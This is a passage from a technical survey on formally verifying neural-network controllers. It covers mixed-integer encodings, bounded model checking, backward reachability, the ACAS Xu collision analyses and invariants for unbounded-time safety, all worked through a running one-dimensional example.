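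Replacing the policy in the running example with u = −0.1 · ReLU(x) delays the false alarm from step two to step ten, because the lower end of the set computed with interval arithmetic falls by 0.1 per step instead of 0.5. But the new policy also moves the state toward zero more slowly. After five steps, a run from 1 is at 0.59, compared with 0.03 under the original policy. If the reward depends on reaching zero quickly, making the policy easier to verify this way reduces the reward.

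Wendl and colleagues observed the same kind of loss in performance. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the version of their method that penalizes only the width of the action set gave the most robust policy, but it climbed to its target more slowly. They note that such policies can do worse than ordinary ones when the disturbance is small or absent. A second version also penalizes the spread in the critic's estimates, and adjusting the balance between the two penalties recovered much of the loss under small disturbances. For the two navigation controllers in the competition, Sasaki and colleagues report verification times but not rewards, so it is unclear how much reward, if any, was given up for the 180-fold saving.

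Set-based training also helped verification tools other than CORA, the toolbox in which Wendl and colleagues implemented it. In their own navigation test, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV all verified the controller trained on sets, though NNV took 32 minutes. Only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the standard controller. Across their benchmarks, set-based training allowed proofs for disturbances up to nine times larger than the other training methods did.

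Adversarial training, tested in the same study, exposes the policy to individual bad observations instead of whole sets. It helped against the kind of attack used in training but did not improve the guaranteed worst-case reward over ordinary training, so a policy that resists every attack someone has tried can still be hard to verify.

Training with sets also takes longer. For the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with the ordinary method, 4.4 with sets in the actor only and 12.4 with sets in both networks. The retrained policy still needs to be verified, and a proof of its safety does not apply to the original policy. Wendl and colleagues also trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but current tools cannot handle its dynamics, so the evidence for those policies is limited to better results under random noise and simulated attacks.

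## Encoding a whole run as one constraint problem

*Bounded model checking* treats every state and disturbance in a run as an unknown number, encodes the conditions that an unsafe run must satisfy, and uses a solver to look for numbers that satisfy them all. Unlike a computed set of states, this encoding records which state at one step leads to which state at the next. "Bounded" means that the number of steps is fixed in advance.

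Let N(x, x′) mean that x′ is a possible next state after x, so that x′ = f(x, π(x)) + w for some w in W. For a horizon T, the solver receives the formula

x₀ ∈ X₀ and N(x₀, x₁) and N(x₁, x₂) and … and N(x_T₋₁, x_T)

and (x₀ ∈ U or x₁ ∈ U or … or x_T ∈ U)

The constraint problem contains one copy of the policy and the dynamics for each of the T steps, and each copy's output state is the next copy's input. The constraints also require at least one state to be unsafe. A solution therefore describes an unsafe run, giving its initial state, the disturbance at every step and all the states that follow. If there is no solution, the system is safe up to step T.

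*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) avoids the long "or" by using a separate query for each step. It checks whether a run can be unsafe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. The first query with a solution, if there is one, gives the shortest unsafe run.

### One ReLU as linear constraints

Solvers can handle very large systems of linear constraints, but a ReLU is only piecewise linear. A *mixed-integer linear program* gets around this by requiring some of the variables to be whole numbers. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and h, with l < 0 < h. Akinwande and colleagues, in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use an encoding from an earlier network verifier, which adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

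y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ h·z

If z = 1, the second and third constraints force y = x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. If z = 0, the first and last force y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. So y equals ReLU(x) in both cases, and z indicates whether the unit is on (1) or off (0). If l and h have the same sign, the unit cannot switch and needs no z.

The solver first lets z take any value from 0 to 1. The permitted pairs (x, y) then fill the triangle between the ReLU and the line joining its two ends. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the exact one. Otherwise, the solver fixes the z variables one at a time by branch-and-bound.

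The triangle depends on l and h, so loose bounds make the problem more work to solve. At x = −1 the true output is 0. With l = −1 and h = 1, the relaxed problem allows only 0, but with l = −100 and h = 100 it allows any output from 0 to 49.5.

### The running example as a query

For the running example with the disturbance, each step contributes the constraints

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5yₜ + wₜ

−0.1 ≤ wₜ ≤ 0.1

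and the four ReLU constraints that link xₜ, yₜ and zₜ. The start satisfies −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, and the last state must satisfy x_T ≤ −2.

At horizon nine there is no solution, because the lowest possible state falls by at most 0.1 per step, so x₉ is at least −1.9. At horizon ten the only solution is x₀ = −1, with every w equal to −0.1 and every z equal to 0.

The amount of branching the solver needs at horizon nine depends on the bounds. The bounds l = −2 and h = 1 are correct at every step, but they let the relaxed problem reach −2.06 at step six, so the solver has to branch to rule that out. If the lower bounds are −1, −1.1, −1.2 and so on, the relaxed problem gives x₉ ≥ −1.9 without any branching.

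At horizon ten, the run only just touches the unsafe set, so the result depends on exact equality. Solvers usually work with rounded numbers and accept constraints violated by a tiny amount, which makes such a result unreliable. At horizon eleven, the lowest state is −2.1, which leaves a margin.

A query over whole runs can also prove properties that reachable sets cannot. One is the earlier goal property, where undisturbed runs from [0.5, 1] enter [0.2, 0.4] at either step one or step two. A solver can look for one run that misses the goal at both steps. Missing it at step one means x₁ > 0.4, so x₀ > 0.8. But then x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.25, which is inside the goal. There is no such run, and the property holds. (Mixed-integer solvers cannot express "strictly greater", so in practice one would prove this for a very slightly wider goal.)

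### One long query or many short ones

In the running example, each step adds one state, one ReLU output, one disturbance and one z. A horizon of T steps therefore needs 4T + 1 variables, or 41 for ten steps. More generally, Hosseini and colleagues prove that if encoding one step needs m variables of a given kind, encoding the states reachable after t steps needs at most (t + 1)m of that kind.

The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of on-off combinations can grow exponentially. One of Sidrane and colleagues' pendulum policies has 50 hidden units, so 25 steps require up to 1,250 on-off variables, and each additional step can multiply the number of combinations by 2⁵⁰. Good bounds rule out most of these combinations, but the remaining search may still be very large.

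Solving a chain of one-step problems instead takes less computation. At each step, the solver finds the lowest and highest value of every state variable, and the resulting box becomes the initial set for the next problem. This loses no precision in the running example, where the true sets are intervals. With several variables, drawing a new box at every step brings back the wrapping effect.

Sidrane and colleagues compute one-step boxes at most steps, but at chosen steps they solve a longer query that starts from the previous chosen step. For a pendulum policy with 100 hidden units, using only one-step boxes took less than four minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove that the angle stays above −0.2167 radians. Adding two ten-step queries and one five-step query proved the bound and raised the time to just under 12 minutes.

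They can also skip the boxes at the checkpoints and ask directly whether an unsafe run exists. The table compares both approaches with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, and NNV, the tool based on star sets. Neither tool was built for this exact task, and Sidrane and colleagues had to add discrete-time support to NNV.

| Method | Pendulum, 25 steps | TORA, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
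| OVERT, reachable sets | verified, 99 s | verified, 232 s |
| OVERT, yes-or-no queries | verified, 77 s | verified, 79 s |
| dReal | no answer in 12 hours | verified, 3.5 hours |
| NNV | unknown, 483 s | no answer in 12 hours |

The gap between the two OVERT rows is much larger for a TORA policy with 300 hidden units, where computing reachable sets took more than 18 hours and the yes-or-no queries took less than nine minutes. To compute a box, the solver must find the exact minimum and maximum of each state variable. For a yes-or-no query, it can stop as soon as it finds one solution or shows that none exists. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the policy's wide layers make the optimization problems particularly hard, but they did not test this.

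One computation of reachable sets can be used to check several properties, while a yes-or-no query has to be solved again for each new property. The query loses less precision, though, because it does not enclose the states in boxes at checkpoints.

Converting the policy to a simpler form can also speed up verification. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, convert ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions into decision trees. Each branching point tests whether a unit is on or which of two actions scores higher, and the algorithm drops branches that no input can reach. The tree gives the same action as the network for every input, so a proof about the tree also applies to the network. Verification was up to 21 times faster for MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a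 hill, but only twice as fast for balancing a pole on a cart.

### Enclosing nonlinear dynamics

A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain a sine or a product of two variables. OVERT therefore encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. It first breaks the dynamics into simple parts by introducing extra variables. For example, sin(x² + y) becomes

a = x², b = a + y, c = sin(b)

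The middle equation is already linear. OVERT replaces the other two with an upper and a lower bound, each made of several line segments.

Where a function curves upwards, a chain of chords lies above it and a chain of tangents lies below it. OVERT places the breakpoints of the chords to make the area between chain and function as small as possible, which leads to the condition

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

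For x² on [0, 1] with two chords, this gives 2x₁ = 1, so the breakpoint is at 0.5. The largest error is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for a single chord. More segments reduce the error but require more on-off variables. Sidrane and colleagues found in their experiments that these extra variables affected the solving time much less than the ones from the policy, so they could use enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%.

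Even a long query needs a preliminary pass with one-step boxes to supply the input ranges, as linear relaxations do. OVERT also moves every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small amount to protect against rounding errors.

If the system has no unsafe run when piecewise-linear bounds replace its dynamics, neither does the original. This would not follow if the piecewise-linear functions only approximated the dynamics, because the true dynamics could then fall outside them. Sidrane and colleagues criticize several earlier methods for this reason, since those methods replace the dynamics with a model fitted to data.

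Products are awkward for OVERT because it rewrites xy as exp(log x + log y), after shifting both variables to make them positive, which adds three nonlinear functions to enclose. OvertPoly, the algorithm in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, uses a grid instead. For a term such as speed times the cosine of the heading, it computes a lower and an upper value at every grid point, cuts the grid into triangles and interpolates between the corners. On-off variables indicate which triangle contains the current state. The encoding can use one variable per triangle, but Akinwande and colleagues also describe one that numbers the triangles in binary, which needs only seven variables for 100 triangles.

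In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues timed both tools on Euler versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. OVERT's verifier took about four and a half hours on the unicycle and 111 seconds on cruise control, while OvertPoly took 66 minutes and 12 seconds, respectively. CLIPPER, which replaces the mixed-integer solver with bound propagation on a GPU, was about 50 times faster than OvertPoly on the unicycle and 24 times faster on cruise control. The older tools also support only four of the 12 instances, mainly because their exact encodings require ReLU policies. OVERT can in principle enclose smooth activation functions like any other nonlinear function, but Sidrane and colleagues tried this only on a network with 25 hidden units and did not expect it to scale as well.

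### Simulating first

A solver's "no solution" answer is useful only if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, a simulation may show this in a fraction of a second, because each step of a run requires only one evaluation of the policy and the dynamics. Tools such as CORA therefore simulate before they attempt a proof.

Whether a simulation finds a violation can depend on its starting state. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both simulated the "more robust" double pendulum controller from the corner of the initial set where every variable has its highest value. JuliaReach found a violation within 18 control periods and finished in 0.4 seconds. For the airplane controller, simulating from the same corner of the initial set revealed a violation within seven control periods.

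A disturbance that changes at every step is much harder to guess. Suppose we simulate the running example from −1 for eleven steps, drawing w uniformly at random from [−0.1, 0.1] at each step. The chance of ending at −2 or below is about one in 82 billion, because nearly every disturbance has to be close to −0.1. A constraint solver finds such a run easily because it works backwards from the unsafe condition as well as forwards from the start.

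A simulated run may reach the unsafe set only because of rounding and integration errors. To confirm the violation, a tool repeats the run with a set-based method, starting from a single point or a very small box. This produces a narrow tube of sets that is guaranteed to contain the true run. If the tube lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment, the true run is unsafe.

The test requires the whole box to lie inside the unsafe set, which is stricter than requiring an overlap. In the running example, the worst run is at exactly −2 after ten steps. Any box around that state, however small, extends above −2, so the test cannot confirm the violation. One step later the run is at −2.1, and a box extending less than 0.1 to either side lies entirely inside the unsafe set.

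When the dynamics are enclosed, a constraint solver's solutions may be spurious, so they need a similar check. Sidrane and colleagues suggest running the original system from the solution's starting state. A safe run doesn't prove the property, because a run from another starting state may still be unsafe.

They found real counterexamples for all three of their car policies, but these reveal little about the policies because every run failed. The property required the car to reach a goal almost ten units away within ten steps of 0.2 seconds, from a starting speed of about 1.5 units per second.

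### Policies with memory

For a policy with memory, Hosseini and colleagues add the network's memory vector h, called its *hidden state*, to the environment's state, so one step maps the pair (xₜ, hₜ) to (xₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁). The solver then treats the hidden state like any other part of the state.

If linear constraints and on-off choices can describe the whole system, every property with a finite horizon is decidable, because checking a linear inequality at a particular step means solving a mixed-integer program of finite size, which an algorithm can always do. Properties with an unlimited horizon are not always decidable.

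Hosseini and colleagues combine two methods. *Bound propagation through time* computes lower and upper bounds on the state and the memory at each step from the bounds at the previous step. It is fast but may return "unknown". *Recursive encoding* builds the exact constraints for step t by adding one new copy of the system to the constraints for step t − 1.

A small network from their paper shows the difference. It receives two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1 and free to change at every step, and computes

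y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z_new = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z_old)

The memory z starts at 0, and the property is that z never exceeds 2 in the first three steps. Interval bounds put y₁ in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 2], so y₁ − y₂ could be as high as 1. The upper bound on z therefore rises to 1, 2 and then 3, and the proof fails at the third step.

In fact, z is always 0. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is zero and the difference is −(x₁ + x₂), and neither value can be positive. The exact encoding keeps the relation between y₁ and y₂, so it proves the property.

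The exact method can still use the bounds. They show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit y₂ never switches off and needs no on-off variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this simplification *adaptive splitting*.

Their printed algorithm for bound propagation contains a mistake. To check an inequality c·x ≤ d over a box, it tests only the corner where every variable is lowest and the corner where every variable is highest. For x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 with both variables in [0, 1], both corners pass, although the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 violates the inequality. A sound check has to set each variable to whichever of its bounds makes c·x larger.

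The largest bounded experiment with a single policy uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land in unpredictable wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The table gives times in seconds for a limit of π/30 radians, or 6 degrees. The unrolled network comes from an older approach, which converts the recurrent network into one without memory that grows with each step.

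| Steps | Unrolled network | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | no answer in 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Adding bounds made the recursive encoding about 3.5 to 4 times faster at ten steps across the three tilt limits that Hosseini and colleagues tested. They describe the speedup as around an order of magnitude, which is only loosely true at ten steps. The speedup over the unrolled network is much larger, more than 100 times after five steps.

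These times are for a version of the environment that replaces the trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations. The verdicts apply only to this approximate environment unless the approximations enclose the true functions, as OVERT's do.

### Several policies in one environment

The encoding also works for several policies. The state contains the memory of every agent, each step contains one copy of every policy, and the next-state rule takes all the agents' actions as input. An agent whose policy is unknown can be modelled as part of the environment, free to choose any permitted action.

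Hosseini and colleagues tested this on Simple Spread, where two or four agents move on a plane and try to cover the same number of landmarks. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units and observes the positions of all agents and landmarks. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one. Each "always" and "eventually" in these properties had a limit of up to nine steps, and because one is nested inside the other, a query can cover states up to 18 steps ahead. With four agents, a single query has up to 1,152 recurrent units. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the step limit.

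## Working backwards from the unsafe states

A forward analysis works out which states runs can reach from the initial set, while a backward analysis works out which states can lead to the unsafe set. The system is safe if no initial state can lead there.

### Predecessor sets

The *predecessor set* of a set S contains every state from which some permitted disturbance leads into S in one step:

Pre(S) = { x : g(x) + w is in S for some w in W }

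The backward algorithm starts with B₀ = U and adds predecessors one step at a time:

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ Pre(Bₖ)

Bₖ therefore contains every state from which some run becomes unsafe within k steps. The algorithm stops if Bₖ contains an initial state, because an unsafe run then exists. It also stops if Bₖ₊₁ equals Bₖ and contains no initial state. No other state can then lead to the unsafe set in any number of steps, so the system is safe for all time. Bₖ can also keep growing indefinitely without containing an initial state, but stopping at horizon T still proves safety for T steps if B_T contains no initial state.

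In the running example without disturbance, the only states that lead to "x is −2 or less" are those that already satisfy it. So B₁ equals B₀, and the search ends after one step with a proof that holds for all time.

With the disturbance, a state of −1.9 can fall to −2, so B₁ contains every x up to −1.9. The boundary moves up by 0.1 per step and reaches −1, the lowest starting state, after ten steps. This matches the ten-step run found earlier.

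The calculation uses the initial set only for the final comparison, so the sets it computes can be reused for other initial sets. If runs start in [−0.5, 1] instead, the system is safe for 14 steps and unsafe at step 15. Continuing the search moves the boundary to 0 after 20 steps, then to 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4. After 23 steps, every state in the original initial set can lead to a violation.

### Outer bounds for avoidance, inner bounds for goals

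Proving that a policy reaches a goal requires a stricter kind of predecessor than proving that it avoids unsafe states. A state that reaches the goal under one disturbance may miss it under another, so the proof must use only states from which every permitted disturbance leads into the goal. In *The FABRIC Strategy*, Akinwande and colleagues call a set of predecessors must-reachable if every permitted disturbance leads to the target, and may-reachable if at least one does.

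Suppose the goal in the running example with the disturbance is [0.2, 0.4]. From any state between 0.2 and 1, some disturbance leads into the goal in one step. The only state from which every disturbance does is 0.6, because it moves to 0.3 plus or minus 0.1, which is exactly the goal.

As in forward analysis, a tool needs an outer bound to prove avoidance. Here, that bound must contain all may-predecessors of the unsafe set. Proving that runs reach a goal instead requires an inner bound, which contains only must-predecessors of the goal. If the tool returned [0.5, 0.7] as the inner bound in the example above, it would wrongly report that success is guaranteed from 0.7, even though the system can move from there to 0.45.

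A January 2026 outline of the same project by Akinwande and colleagues defines both tests with must-predecessors, which is unsound for avoidance. In the running example, the must-predecessors of "−2 or less" are the states up to −2.1 after one step backwards, up to −2.2 after two, and so on. These sets move away from the initial set, so the disturbed system would pass the test as safe. The outline's optimization problem lets the solver choose the disturbance, so the calculation bounds the correct set even though the definition is wrong. The FABRIC paper defines the two sets separately.

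### Running a network backwards

A ReLU network generally has no inverse, because many inputs can share an output. In the running example, the action −0.25 comes only from x = 0.5, but the action 0 comes from every state at or below zero. In a larger network, any ReLU unit that outputs zero could likewise have had any input at or below zero.

Marzari and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for a single decision, which is to find the *preimage* of the forbidden outputs, meaning all inputs in a given region that produce one. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. On a VerticalCAS task in their comparison, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe inputs without including any safe ones. PREMAP's result helps an engineer see where a policy fails, but it cannot prove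 that the policy avoids unsafe states, because an unsafe run could pass through the missing 9.2%. Another method, INVPROP, computes outer bounds, which contain all the unsafe inputs, but it has difficulty with large policies.

The linear relaxations used in forward analysis also work less well in backward analysis. They need a range for every unit's input, which a forward tool gets from the current set of states. A backward tool has yet to compute that set, so it must start from the whole region where the system might operate.

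*Domain refinement* reduces this problem by repeating the calculation. Suppose the running example has no disturbance and x may lie anywhere from −10 to 10. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5x + 5, which gives

g(x) ≥ 0.75x − 2.5

Under this bound, every x up to 0.67 could be a predecessor of −2 or less, so the computed set overlaps the initial set. The tool then repeats the calculation on [−10, 0.67], where the upper line is much lower, and the limit drops to −1.74. On [−10, −1.74] the unit is always off, so the third round gives the exact limit, −2. Each round's result contains every true predecessor, so the tool can restrict the next round to that result without losing any.

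Everett and colleagues developed this technique for linear dynamics, and Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear dynamics by combining it with their mixed-integer encoding. Over five backward steps, refinement reduced the volume of the computed set by a factor of about 3.5 for the unicycle and about 200 for the attitude control of a rigid body.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft to turn, whereas VerticalCAS tells it to climb or descend. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the system's designers calculated the policy by dynamic programming. Storing the resulting tables would have taken hundreds of gigabytes. Downsampling reduced them to two gigabytes, and engineers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce them in five megabytes. Although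 the policy was not learned by trial and error, verifying it poses the same problem as verifying one that was.

There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Once per second, the network in use selects "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, which is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

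The ACAS Xu networks became one of the most widely used benchmarks for step-wise verifiers. A typical property might require that a network never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that network approximations like these need exhaustive safety verification before they can be certified for aircraft. But the closed-loop studies before 2022 covered only small sets of starting states.

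Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover all of them. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favor the system. They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier can run it on each one instead of computing a preimage.

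An unsafe state is one with τ at zero and less than 500 feet of horizontal distance. Starting from a small set of such states, the algorithm does the following:

1. Assume one of the five advisories for the last second and reverse that second of flight. For a fixed advisory the motion is linear and invertible, so this step is exact.
2. List the grid points that cover the resulting set and run the appropriate network on each. Keep the parts of the set where the network does issue the assumed advisory.
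3. If a remaining grid point puts the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, it is a possible start. An unsafe run of the rounded system exists.
4. Otherwise, repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no run ends in the original set.

With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the unsafe states fall into 1,267,200 pieces:

4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 advisories × 2 cases for τ

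The two cases are aircraft at the same altitude, where τ stays at zero, and aircraft losing vertical separation, where τ counts down.

The search usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the run from its starting state with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still collided. If a replay is safe, their method halves one of the grid spacings and searches again.

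In one of these runs, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back, and the distance falls to 253 feet. If the ownship had held its course, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, according to the equations for straight flight.

In another run, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but at the opposite end of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

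Random simulation found far fewer kinds of failure. In 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each, aircraft at the same altitude collided about 17 times per batch. With τ counting down, aircraft collided about seven times in all 150 million runs. The fastest ownship in any simulated same-altitude collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882.

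Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for part of the operating range. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, the algorithm checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no unsafe run. The proof covers only the rounded system, so to use it on an aircraft, engineers would have to build the rounding into the controller, which would then behave like a large lookup table again. When Bak and Tran extended the range down to 950 feet per second, they found another case in which the original networks led to a collision.

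The results also depend on the intruder flying straight. In one million simulations per case, Sheikhi and Bak found collisions in 0.0008% of runs with a straight-flying intruder and in 0.04% to 0.06% with one that turned constantly. They judged that the tools of 2023 could not complete a full verification. But the collisions show that the full property is false, so even a perfect tool could prove safety only for part of the operating range.

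Bak and Tran studied networks compressed from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and they describe the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, as still under development. Their finding does not show that the original table or a later version is unsafe.

### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC, the strategy of Akinwande and colleagues, splits a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe states, it checks that no forward set contains an unsafe state and that the last forward set does not overlap any backward set.

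In the running example with disturbance, the lowest state reachable after five forward steps is −1.5, and four backward steps from the unsafe states give all states up to −1.6. These sets do not overlap, so the system is safe for nine steps. A fifth backward step moves the boundary to −1.5, where the two sets meet.

A proof that runs reach a goal must show that the last forward set lies inside an inner backward set. FABRIC finds a candidate for this backward set by sampling points from an outer set and keeping those whose successors all lie in the target. It fits a box within these points, then uses forward analysis to check that all successors of the whole box lie in the target. Because of this check, a bad sample can waste time but cannot make the proof unsound.

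Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on Euler versions of three ARCH-COMP systems. Their policies imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead. The table gives times in seconds for the largest policies:

| System | Backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 5 of 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 of 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
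| Attitude control | 2 of 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

The paper reports speedups of more than seven times for the unicycle. But one forward analysis proves both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When the times for both runs are added, the speedup for the unicycle falls to 3.7 times, and FABRIC takes about twice as long as forward analysis on attitude control.

Replacing three of the unicycle's 50 steps saves a surprising amount of time. If both methods treat the first 47 steps alike, the last three forward steps must take at least 2,500 of the 2,928 seconds. The saving may therefore come from avoiding one very hard query near the end, and dividing the forward steps differently might save some of that time too.

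### One set for both directions

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes one set for both forward and backward analysis. The set contains every pair (x₁, xₜ) such that a run starting at x₁ is at xₜ at time t. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting xₜ to the unsafe set gives the starting states that lead to it at time t.

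This approach also helps when the policy has memory. An ordinary backward step would have to consider every memory vector the policy might have at that moment. Zhang and Xu build the pairs forwards, starting from a memory vector of zero, so each pair comes from a run the system can produce.

They store the pairs in a *hybrid zonotope*, which is a constrained zonotope with additional coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. These coefficients act like on-off variables and let the set have bends and separate parts, so it can represent a ReLU exactly. Each ReLU that may switch adds one of these coefficients, four continuous coefficients and three equations.

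To limit the size, a user can choose how many ReLUs to represent exactly. The method replaces the others with triangles. If a ReLU's input lies between l and h, its triangle has an area of −l·h/2, and the method represents the ReLUs with the largest areas exactly. Representing more ReLUs exactly never makes the computed set larger.

Zhang and Xu demonstrated this on two carts connected by springs, using a recurrent network with four units for the dynamics and another with eight for the controller. At the fifth time point, only nine ReLUs could switch, so an exact calculation was practical. It found all the starting states from which runs reach a chosen unsafe box. The result applies to the trained dynamics network but not necessarily to the carts, because the network's error has no known bound.

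### When each direction pays

Forward analysis usually works better when the initial set is small, because most units of the network then stay either on or off, whereas backward analysis has to start with a large operating region. Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for this reason and use backward sets mainly to find the starting states that lead to a failure.

An ACAS Xu encounter can begin from any direction and at almost any speed, but it must end within a 500-foot circle to count as a collision. A 2019 forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with smaller networks, divided the problem into 74 million pieces and took 227 processor hours at fixed speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's backward method needed 38,400 pieces for the larger ACAS Xu networks and took 61 seconds on 128 processors, or at most about 2.2 processor hours. The comparison somewhat favors the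 backward method, because that method verifies rounded networks without sensor errors, while the forward method can include sensor errors and delays in the pilot's response.

Backward sets grow where the policy pulls states together, even though forward sets shrink there, and they shrink where the motion spreads states apart. In the running example, the policy halves positive states, so a backward step doubles them, and the boundary moves from 0.6 to 1.4.

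## Proving safety with no time limit

With the disturbance, the running example is safe for nine steps and unsafe at the tenth. The sets for the first nine steps don't rule this out, and checking a longer horizon still leaves the steps after it unchecked.

Tools that push sets of states through the closed loop can give guarantees for unlimited time if the computed sets stop growing, because a finite calculation then covers runs of any length. *Vancomycert* concludes that these tools cannot give such guarantees, because their errors compound from step to step. That is a fair description of most of these tools, but too strong as a general claim.

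### What undecidability rules out

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every question about runs with no time limit, even for one policy in a very simple environment. The policy observes the whole state, and the next state is a copy of its action, so the closed loop is a recurrent network whose output becomes its next input. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by storing the machine's memory in the digits of its internal numbers. One can build the network so that its first output rises above a threshold c exactly when the simulated program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether this output ever exceeds c could therefore decide whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. If the states with this output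 above c are the unsafe ones, the policy is safe exactly when the program never halts, so no algorithm can decide safety in every case.

Hosseini and colleagues also found an error in Akintunde and colleagues' earlier proof of undecidability for policies without memory. That proof builds a step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because any finite combination of them is continuous. The theorem can still be proved using the copying environment. If the policy outputs its whole memory vector as the action and the environment returns it as the next state, the policy needs no memory of its own.

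The result still allows proofs for particular systems. If linear constraints and on-off choices describe a system exactly, a solver that checks one step, then two, then three will eventually find an unsafe run if there is one. But every sound method must fail to prove some safe systems safe. Otherwise, running it alongside the search for unsafe runs would settle every case, which the result rules out. For the same reason, no computable formula can give a number of steps for each system such that if no run becomes unsafe within that many steps, none ever will.

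The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which real processors cannot store. A memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values. If the environment is also finite, checking every state would in principle determine whether a run can reach an unsafe one, but there are too many states for any computer to check.

### When the computed sets stop growing

The forward algorithm needs only one more test to cover unlimited time. After computing Eₖ, the tool checks whether

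Eₖ ⊆ E₀ ∪ E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₖ₋₁

If this holds, every successor of a state in the right-hand union is also in that union, so no run ever leaves it. If the union also contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

In the running example without disturbance, E₀ is [−1, 1] and E₁ is [−1, 0.5], so the test succeeds after one step. It even succeeds with the poor slope α = 0, which gives E₁ = [−1, 1].

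Exact sets can fail this test where larger approximations pass. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.5 and every run starts at 0. The state goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so the union of reachable states grows at every step. The interval [0, 1] is much larger than the true reachable set, but it passes the test because every run that starts in it stays in it. A tighter enclosure is never worse over a fixed horizon, but a tool may have to give up some precision on purpose to prove safety over unlimited time.

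With the disturbance, the policy in the running example fails because it never pushes a negative state up. A two-sided policy repairs this:

u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x)

This equals −0.5x, so the next state is 0.5x + w. With w in [−0.1, 0.1], the initial set [−1, 1] maps into [−0.6, 0.6]. Because this interval lies inside the initial set, the new system is safe forever.

### Invariants and where to look for them

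It does not matter how one finds an invariant. Any set J proves safety for all time if it contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and satisfies

g(x) + w is in J for every x in J and every w in W

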